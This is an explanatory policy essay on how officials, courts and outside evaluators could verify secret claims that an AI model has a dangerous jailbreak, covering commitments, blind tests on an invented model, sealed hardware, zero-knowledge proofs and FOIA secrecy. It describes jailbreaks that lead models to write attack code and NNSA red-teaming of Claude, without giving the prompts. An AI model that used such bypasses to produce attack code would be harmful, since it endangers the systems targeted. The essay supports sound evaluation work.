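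The culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, decided in 2021 not to publish the board's next report, and none has appeared since, according to Total Telecom. It is unclear whether the board still writes them. An equivalent board for AI would need a legal duty to publish its reports, so that no minister could quietly stop them.

It would also have to work faster. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each product at least every two years, and an AI company may release several models in that time.

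### A marking key from the nuclear agency

In some fields an agency can't share what a tester needs to know to judge an answer. For example, much of the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous question about nuclear weapons is classified. In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, announced a way around this.

The agency's experts spent a year attacking Claude to see what it would reveal, and used the experience to list the signs of a worrying conversation, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The partners used the list to build a classifier that separates such conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. They tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, so they didn't need real users' chats, and the agency's experts checked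 its classifications, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests and had already begun using the classifier on some of Claude's traffic.

A score of 96 percent on 300 prompts means about a dozen mistakes. How serious they are depends on whether the classifier missed a bomb designer or wrongly flagged a student. According to Axios, the invented prompts were used for both training and testing. If any single prompt was used for both, the score is too high. The score also measures only how often the classifier agreed with the NNSA, and people without clearances can't check whether the NNSA was right.

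Still, the NNSA kept its weapons knowledge secret while giving Anthropic a list of warning signs and a set of marks. An agency could do something similar for Heron. The developer's engineers could try the jailbreak themselves, and a cleared laboratory could mark each output as dangerous or harmless without explaining why. The engineers could then measure whether a fix worked. The laboratory would have to limit how many outputs it marked, because a clever engineer with enough marks could work out the rule behind them.

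### The aluminum tubes

Cleared experts may also disagree, and officials can then choose the answer they prefer. In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought the tubes would make poor rotors, and noticed that they matched the dimensions of tubes Iraq had already used for artillery rockets. Both groups had clearances and much the same evidence. The Army's center for foreign ground weapons sided with the CIA because it judged the tubes poorly suited to rockets.

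In October 2002 the agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. Most endorsed the CIA's view, but the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The unclassified paper that the CIA released that month mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It omitted that these included the government's own centrifuge experts, so readers could easily have taken them for a few isolated skeptics.

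International nuclear inspectors examined the factories, documents and rockets in Iraq. On March 7, 2003, they told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence the tubes were for anything except rockets. The invasion began two weeks later. The American team that searched Iraq afterwards came to the same conclusion, and in 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the CIA's handling of the question.

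Repeating a test inside the government is not enough if officials can secretly ignore the result. If CAISI had told Lutnick in June that Amazon's jailbreak was minor and the National Security Agency had disagreed, the public would probably have heard only that the experts were concerned. The public report should therefore include any disagreement and the dissenters' fields of expertise. Publishing these would reveal nothing about the evidence.

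The inspectors also succeeded without the CIA's whole file. They knew the accusation and had access to the factories. An outside team that knew roughly what a jailbreak was supposed to do, and had a copy of the model, could likewise check much of the claim without an agency's sources.

### One discovery in the open and one in secret

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two American standards built on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations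 to keep moving to the new standards. Its assessment is also dated November, so its members had probably seen the papers before publication.

The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so any cryptographer can check them without trusting the panel and then argue about what the result means for real systems.

The other discoveries are unpublished and concern cryptography now in use. The Record (2026) reported that they led American officials to urge a faster switch that week, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat." It also reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the threat. The agency said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work. Outsiders don't know which systems are at risk or what an attack would cost, so the panel had nothing to assess.

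The difference is reasonable because Anthropic's attack doesn't break anything in use, whereas organizations may need years to replace the cryptography they already have. Organizations also risked little by following the advice without proof, since they were supposed to be moving to the new standards anyway. An order that takes a product off the market does far more harm if the claim is wrong, so it deserves much more checking. For a secret as sensitive as this one, a few cleared panel members could read the proof and publish only whether it works and roughly how urgent the problem is.

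### The White House Accord's auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

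It is unclear who counts as an auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators." An auditor in the ordinary sense checks whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator tries to break the model, so only an evaluator would be much use in a dispute over a jailbreak.

Auditors themselves have asked for rules. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, writes about a loophole in the accord and raises the question of who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that would benefit from such rules, but they have a point, because without rules a company could hire the firm least likely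 to embarrass it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, states that evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and never take payment that depends on their findings. It also states that they should be open about their methods and the access they had.

Anthropic has taken some steps toward this. It has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, which the forum's conditions would rule out if the business is significant. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Evelyn Aswad questions whether Anthropic's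 approach will produce meaningful oversight.

The government may not trust these evaluators either. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned about AI risk. An evaluator whom officials regard as partisan won't persuade them that a jailbreak is harmless, however good its tests are.

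The commitments the White House published on December 3 do not mention security clearances and concern only the companies' own safety teams, controls and boards. So the auditors may test what a company claims about its model, but nothing entitles them to see or test what an agency claims about it. Even an auditor with a clearance would lack a need to know. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force behind these deadlines, so the task force may not be eager to add such a right.

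The auditors could still help a company that faces a secret accusation. An evaluator who had tested Fable 5's safeguards before June 12 would have had a record of how they behaved from before anyone had a reason to slant it. Officials could have given that evaluator the reworded request and gotten an independent answer over the weekend. The evaluator would not have needed a clearance if Amazon's report was unclassified. For a classified jailbreak, each auditor would need a few cleared staff, and the agency would have to agree to give them the method. The companies could arrange for the cleared staff themselves, starting now because clearances take months.

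## Proving that a vulnerability exists without revealing it

A judge, a cleared lawyer or a second laboratory can check an agency's evidence only if the agency shows it to them. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on alternatives that let someone who holds a secret convince a checker that one statement about it is true without revealing anything else. The simplest need little more than a free program and a web page. The most advanced can prove that a piece of software has a flaw without showing where it is.

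### Checking a warhead without measuring it

The idea is easiest to see in a 2014 proposal for verifying nuclear warheads. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads. An inspector must confirm that an object is a real warhead, not a decoy, but the host country will not reveal the design. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, which lets the inspector see only an approved result, such as a pass or a fail. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard to certify. The inspector may suspect that the host rigged the equipment, and the host may suspect that the equipment stores the measurements.

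Their alternative avoids recording the secret in the first place:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that both accept as genuine.
2. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of a genuine warhead. Detectors that will receive many neutrons start with a low count, and the others start with a high one.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
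4. The host shines neutrons through both.

If both objects are genuine, the neutrons add the counts missing from the negative, so every detector ends up with about the same total and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A host with a decoy could load one set of detectors with the decoy's negative, but half the time the inspector would put that set behind the reference warhead and see the mismatch. A cheating host would get through five rounds 1 time in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

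*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) presents calculations in which removing material from a warhead was clearly detectable. Researchers later compared objects this way in a laboratory, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe the procedure as template matching, meaning that it shows only whether an object matches the reference. If the reference is itself a decoy, other decoys that match it will pass. In a dispute over an AI model, the equivalent of the reference is the rule for what counts as a successful attack. If that rule is bad, even a perfect proof won't show that a real vulnerability exists.

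### Commitments

The host has to load the detectors before learning where they will go. An agency can bind itself in a similar way by publishing a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes a secret statement now so that people can check it later.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find two documents with the same string. An agency would write down its evidence, add a long random number (a salt), and publish the hash of the two together. If it later releases the document and the salt, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

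The salt prevents guessing. Suppose officials committed to the sentence "The group using the jailbreak is based in" followed by the name of a country. Without a salt, anyone could hash the sentence for every country in under a second and see which hash matched the commitment.

Anthropic has published commitments for unpatched software flaws since April 2026. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described some of these flaws without naming the software and published hashes of the reports. They promised to replace each hash with the report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw.

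A public ledger followed. On November 2 it held 7,349 hashes, and by then Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a file with the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings and a fingerprint of the working demonstration. The listed contents don't include a salt. The omission is probably safe here because nobody could guess pages of technical detail word for word, but an agency hashing a one-sentence secret would need a salt.

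A hash proves very little until somebody opens the file. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that their files "could be empty." The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash, so a skeptic should rely on an archived copy of the page for the date.

A dishonest agency could also commit to a hundred predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's ledger partly guards against this because the company never removes a hash and marks the findings it withdraws. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers never learn what was in the file.

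The publisher also has to keep its promise to reveal the findings. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that ten findings had passed the company's 90-day deadline without being revealed, and that 168 more would reach it within a month.

A commitment would be useful even for a classified file that the agency may never be able to reveal. A judge with access to the file could compute the hash and confirm that this was the evidence officials had on the day they acted. In the Hesai case, a commitment made on the day of the listing would have shown whether the news article that the Defense Department added to the record late was already in the file. It would have taken a few minutes and revealed nothing, so agencies have little excuse not to publish one with every order that rests on withheld evidence.

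### A blind test on forty tasks

A commitment fixes a claim without testing it. To test the claim, somebody has to try the secret method on tasks that the method's owners did not choose. Suppose the agency now claims that its method gets Heron, the invented model, to write attack code for industrial software in general, not only for one water-pump controller. The numbers below are invented for this test.

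1. The agency commits to its method, including the number of tries it needs per task. The developer commits to the exact build of Heron and its safeguards.
2. Only then does a neutral party, such as a university laboratory, draw 40 new tasks at random from a large pool.
3. The agency's staff use the method on Heron for each task. An observer makes sure that the answers come from the model and that the staff don't improve them.
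4. The neutral party gives the same tasks to Heron in plain words, without the method. It also gives them to a rival model that is open to the public, again in plain words.
5. Graders run each answer on a simulator, without knowing which model wrote it, and report only pass or fail.
6. A cleared evaluator confirms that the method the staff used matches the commitment.

The public sees the totals:

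| Test | Passes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron with the secret method | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60 to 86% |
| Heron without it | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0 to 9% |
| Rival without any bypass | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55 to 82% |

Another draw of 40 tasks would have given a slightly different score, so the interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

The bypass is real, because luck can't explain a jump from 0 to 30 and the agency could not have prepared for tasks that nobody had drawn yet. This establishes one of the four premises behind a risk claim, that the behavior is real and repeatable, without revealing the method to anyone outside the test.

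The test doesn't settle whether Heron gives attackers an advantage. Heron scored 5 points more than the rival, and the margin of error on that gap is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 40) ≈ 0.195,

or about 20 points either way. The rival could really be 15 points better, or Heron could be 25 points better. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take

1.96² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² ≈ 153

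tasks per model. Even then, a gap of 5 points would be too small to tell from no gap at all. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 611 tasks.

The neutral party can narrow the margin of error somewhat without more testing, because both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose both passed 25, only Heron passed 5, only the rival passed 3, and both failed the other 7. The models then differed on 8 tasks, and the margin shrinks to about 14 points. The graders can publish those four counts without identifying the tasks.

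So 40 tasks are enough to refute a claim by an official that Heron is far beyond anything on the market, since a lead of much more than 25 points doesn't fit the result. They can't rule out that Heron is slightly better, so the developer shouldn't claim that the test proved the models equal.

### Who picks the tasks, and what the answers reveal

Whoever chooses the tasks in the pool can largely decide the result of the comparison. Easy tasks would make Heron look harmless, and very hard ones would make the jailbreak look useless. An agency could also fill the pool with the one kind of software that Heron handles unusually well. Each side should contribute half of the tasks and be allowed to reject a few of the other side's. The neutral party should then sort the pool by difficulty and draw the same number of tasks from each level. The result still covers only the kinds of task in the pool,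 so the parties should publish a general description of the pool.

The agency has another reason to want a say in the tasks, since each must be hard enough to be a meaningful test, and people who know the real threat may know which ones are. If they can't explain why without revealing a secret, they can add those tasks to the pool without comment and leave the selection to the draw.

The answers can reveal the secret. An answer that passes is working attack code, and its wording may hint at how the staff phrased the request. So the graders should work on a secure system and release only the totals. A total between 0 and 40 has 41 possible values, so it reveals less than 6 bits of information. A list of which tasks passed could reveal up to 40 bits, and might show an attacker which industrial software to target.

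Each repeat of the test reveals more about the method, and a developer that could order a new round after every change to its safety classifier would gradually learn what the method depends on. That knowledge would help the developer fix the flaw, but it is a problem if the agency thinks it can't trust the developer, so the two sides should agree on the number of rounds beforehand.

### Sealed hardware

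In the blind test, as in a test by a court's adviser, running Heron could show the developer the agency's prompts or give the agency the developer's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside testing of companies' models has to protect both sides.

Some modern processors can do this with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area whose contents the chip encrypts so that even the owner of the machine can't read them. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which program is running inside, using a key that never leaves it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a way of testing models on this:

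1. The tester writes the test program and its questions, and a regulator approves them.
2. The enclave starts from a public program that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a fingerprint of that program, and both sides check the signature.
3. The developer encrypts its model and the tester encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
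5. The chip signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The signed record goes into a public log.

In our example, the agency's method would be part of the encrypted test. The developer would never see the prompts, the agency would never see the weights, and the public could check the signature on the total.

The public service can also run in an enclave, so that each user can verify that the model answering them is the one the tester examined. The engineers at the Huawei centre had no such check, and struggled to show that the code they had read was the code in British networks. For Heron, the safety classifier would have to run in the enclave too, because the dispute is about the model and classifier together.

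In the first prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave without a graphics processor. They had to compress the model to fit, and it produced fewer than 2 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. They report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much, but the prices they give, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, imply about 48 times. The lower figure seems to leave out the cost of the enclave.

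Nvidia's graphics processors now support sealed computing, which has removed most of this penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts what remains at under 7 percent for a model of that size and close to zero for one with 70 billion parameters. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried a sealed test using GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the nonprofit's software has now handled a company's confidential model and a tester's confidential questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a similar system, in which testers first write their questions against a mock version of the model. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which includes CAISI, has an agreement to use OpenMined's software for evaluations. The department,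 which issued the June 2026 order, could therefore probably arrange such a test itself.

Everyone has to trust the company that made the chip, and someone with physical access to the machine can defeat the enclave's protection. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes how researchers put a device between the processor and its memory and extracted signing keys from machines that passed every check. With those keys, they could run a program outside the enclave and sign a false statement that it had run inside. Intel (2025) replied that it had always considered such physical attacks out of scope for its product.

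So neither the agency nor the developer should own the machine. Intelligence agencies are among the few organizations that could easily carry out a physical attack, and they might want the weights. A data center that neither side controls, with guards from both, would be safer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' chips, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But every additional chip is another place from which the model or the prompts could leak.

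The enclave will also run a flawed test exactly as written. If the simulator's password check is turned off, as in the laboratory's original file on Heron, the signature will be valid but the result will still be wrong. Someone who knows industrial equipment has to read the test program first. They should also check that the program can't leak parts of the weights through the result. That risk is another reason to release only a total.

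### Zero-knowledge proofs of software flaws

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The checker relies on mathematics and the software that applies it, rather than on a trusted chip.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) shows how to prove that a program has a flaw without revealing the input that triggers it. The paper's tool translates the program's public source code into instructions for a very simple imaginary computer. The prover runs the program on that computer with the secret input and records every step. The tool also produces a huge set of equations that have a solution only if some input makes the program commit a particular kind of error, such as writing outside the memory it is supposed to use. The recorded run supplies the solution. The prover and the checker then exchange messages, including random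 challenges from the checker, until the checker is convinced that the prover knows a solution. A prover without one would almost certainly fail the challenges.

They tried it on three flaws:

| Program | Size (instructions) | Steps to trigger the flaw | Time for the proof | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, which converts images for a game console | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, which handles audio and video | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
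| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let strangers read passwords and keys from servers' memory. The proof reveals the name of the program, the kind of error and an upper limit on the number of steps, but not that the flaw was in the code for "heartbeat" messages. For an unpatched flaw, the name of the program alone may be more than an agency wants to reveal. All three flaws were old and patched, so the experiment shows that the method works, but not how much an attacker could infer from a proof about a new flaw.

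With newer tools, the prover doesn't have to build the equations for each program. A zero-knowledge virtual machine can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly on a secret input. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes using such a machine to prove that someone can drain money from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, without publishing the steps. These tools are still very slow. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), compiling an 83-kilobyte file took 979 seconds with a proof and 0.07 seconds without. Checking the proof took 69 seconds.

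In March 2026 Google used such a proof for an attack that it had not published. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with far fewer resources than earlier methods. The researchers kept the quantum circuit secret and proved that it met stated limits on size. A checking program ran the circuit on 9,024 inputs determined by a hash of the circuit, so the researchers could not simply pick inputs that suited it. The hash replaced the neutral party in the blind test. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) says that Google consulted the US government first and urges other researchers to do the same.

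This is close to what an agency might do with a secret vulnerability, and it went wrong in two instructive ways.

The first concerned the proof. Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better circuit that did not exist, as it describes in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). One of several bugs in the checking program let a circuit use the most resource-intensive kind of operation without the program counting it, so the forged proof listed none of them, against Google's 2.1 million. Google's original software accepted the forgery. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs "redistribute" trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, rather than removing the need for it.

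Other researchers have found similar problems elsewhere. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that an attacker could get six proof systems to accept false statements. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) found 14 previously unknown flaws in systems already in use, all since patched. According to *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), a bug in a proof system led to a theft of about $1.9 million in September, even though the victim had written its own part correctly. The paper also shows that a faulty compiler can lead to a valid proof about a program nobody meant to write. An agency that published a proof of a vulnerability would therefore also need to publish the checking program and give outsiders a few weeks to attack it.

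The second concerned the secret, which lasted two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, read the Google team's earlier papers and worked out circuits that needed similar resources and were better on one measure. Gidney, who helped design the originals, had expected this. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he gives three reasons why he now thinks such proofs are the wrong strategy. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals and spies learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

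The first two reasons apply at least as strongly to a jailbreak, because anyone with an account can look for one. But an agency that has restricted a model over a jailbreak has already announced that the jailbreak exists, so a proof would add little unless it revealed new details, such as the kind of software involved. Both reasons are stronger arguments against publishing a proof about a flaw that nobody suspects.

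Jailbreaks pose a more basic difficulty. To prove that Heron gave a certain answer, the prover must know both the prompt and the weights. The agency has the prompt and the developer has the weights, so neither can produce the proof without the other's secret. The proof would also require far more computation. One token from a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations, while the OpenSSL proof covered 1.3 million steps. Specialized tools for neural networks are much faster than a general one would be, but Schnabl and colleagues considered them orders of magnitude slower than sealed hardware. An agency could use one on a small open model, whose weights are public, but an enclave would be better for anything like Fable 5.

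If Heron has written code that breaks a certain program, the agency could instead use a tool like Cheesecloth to prove that it has a working attack on that program. But the agency's own hackers or a rival model might have written the attack. To show that it came from Heron, the agency would also need a signed record from an enclave, and with that record it might not need the proof.

### Likely harm and the right remedy

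These methods all check things that a computer can run or a grader can mark, but likely harm depends on people and on thousands of systems outside the test. A commitment can show that an intercepted message was in the file before the order, but not that the message was genuine or that the analysts understood it.

Cryptography can help check one part of this premise. Suppose the agency has a list of accounts that it links to a foreign group, and the developer has a list of accounts that sent Heron suspicious requests. Private set intersection lets them find the accounts on both lists without either side seeing the rest of the other's list. If there were no matches, the claim that the group was already using Heron would look weaker, though the group might have accounts that the agency doesn't know about. If there were ten matches, a court would know that those accounts had sent Heron suspicious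 requests, but it would still have to ask how the agency had linked them to the group.

A proof can't show that a restriction fits the danger either, because that depends on how much risk people should accept and in exchange for what. Two officials could accept every number in the blind test and still disagree. One might think that no public model should write working attack code 75 percent of the time, and want to restrict the rival too. The other might let both models stay on the market and require Heron's developer to block the bypass method. Neither could easily defend restricting Heron alone because of what it can do, since the rival passed 28 of the same 40 tasks without any bypass.

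## What the public can find out

Rival developers, customers and voters never see an agency's secret file. They have only what the government publishes, what they can force it to release, and what they can measure themselves. The US government began publishing less in the summer of 2026.

### The unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the order against Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release, and certain "trusted partners" get it before the general public. Officials finished the voluntary framework setting out the terms by their August 1 deadline.

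The White House did not publish its AI framework. The executive order makes the benchmark and the threshold for covered models secret, but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that some things may be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed at White House meetings on August 4. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs.

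Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House framework. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia are also allowed to know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview.

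The critics are partly right. Open-source developers lose little for now, because the framework does not apply to them. The big laboratories carry most of the burden, because a review delays only companies whose models are good enough to be covered. But a smaller company building a closed model can't tell how close it is to being covered or what the secure storage would cost. It may also decide not to volunteer because it knows too little. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) found this worry in the industry.

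The choice of trusted partners affects many more companies, because a firm that gets a strong model a month early can find and fix flaws in its own software before its competitors can fix theirs. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, the standards agency, to publish criteria for choosing the partners. Nobody outside the process knows what criteria, if any, are used now.

It is also doubtful how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. In late June, OpenAI agreed to a government request, made without any public order, to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. Any company deciding whether to agree would have remembered what happened to Fable 5 two weeks earlier.

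The framework was still unpublished on October 13, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not say whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer probably matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to Fable 5 in June. On October 30 the government refused to release the framework, and nobody appears to have reported its publication since.

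### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI-testing unit, to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Three days later the department acted against Fable 5.

CAISI had already shown that it could publish a comparison of jailbreaks safely. In September 2025 it reported that, when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Nine months later, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for much the same kind of comparison.

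Members of both parties want CAISI to publish more. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two senior White House officials to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models (Khanna, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, 2026). It is unclear whether CAISI published those evaluations before the pause or during it.

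A short pause was defensible because agencies had to work out which results the new rules made secret. But figures like 94 and 8 percent don't need months of review.

### The Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The first exemption protects records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret part.

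A requester who is refused can sue. By law, the judge decides the matter afresh and the agency has to justify its refusal. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that judges could not review whether a record was properly classified, but Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, to let them read the records in private. In practice, judges usually rely on a written statement from an official explaining how disclosure would do harm. Courts give such statements substantial weight and accept an explanation that is logical or plausible. A requester who has never seen the record will struggle to show that the explanation fails this test.

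The agency normally has to list the records it is withholding, with a date, a description and an exemption for each. This list is called a Vaughn index, after the 1973 case Vaughn v. Rosen. If even the existence of a record is secret, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record.

People who request secret records are more likely to get them if officials have already discussed the contents publicly. In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York ordered the Justice Department to release much of a memo on the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who died in a drone strike in Yemen. Officials had already made the legal reasoning public, so the court saw no reason to keep that part of the memo secret, though it let the government withhold the intelligence. A request for the legal analysis behind an order against a model would be similar, and is more likely to succeed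 than a request for the jailbreak.

### Protect Democracy's suit

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, and for the same information about Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. Protect Democracy's lawyers wrote in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records "is measured in weeks." California's legislature, for instance, was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

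Agencies have ten days to decide whether to expedite a public records request. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director answered in time, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

Within two weeks the White House science office sent 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of them, mostly covered by gray boxes. They show that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussion, but almost nothing else is readable.

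Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. Despite this, the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 it withheld every page of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index:

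| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | July 31 | Classified; protected by another statute; privileged |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Privileged |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | Classified; protected by another statute; confidential business information |

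The claim that the framework is classified seems to conflict with what the White House official told Axios in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the companies may have seen a different version. Officials may also have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this, but only one document at a time and with the involvement of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official. A judge could ask when the framework was classified and who approved it. But the July 2025 ruling excused an agency's missed steps, so a mistake here might not be enough to win the case.

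In its letter, the government also predicts "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that matches neither the standard for Secret information nor the one for Top Secret. This may be careless drafting, but a judge might want to know which level officials had in mind.

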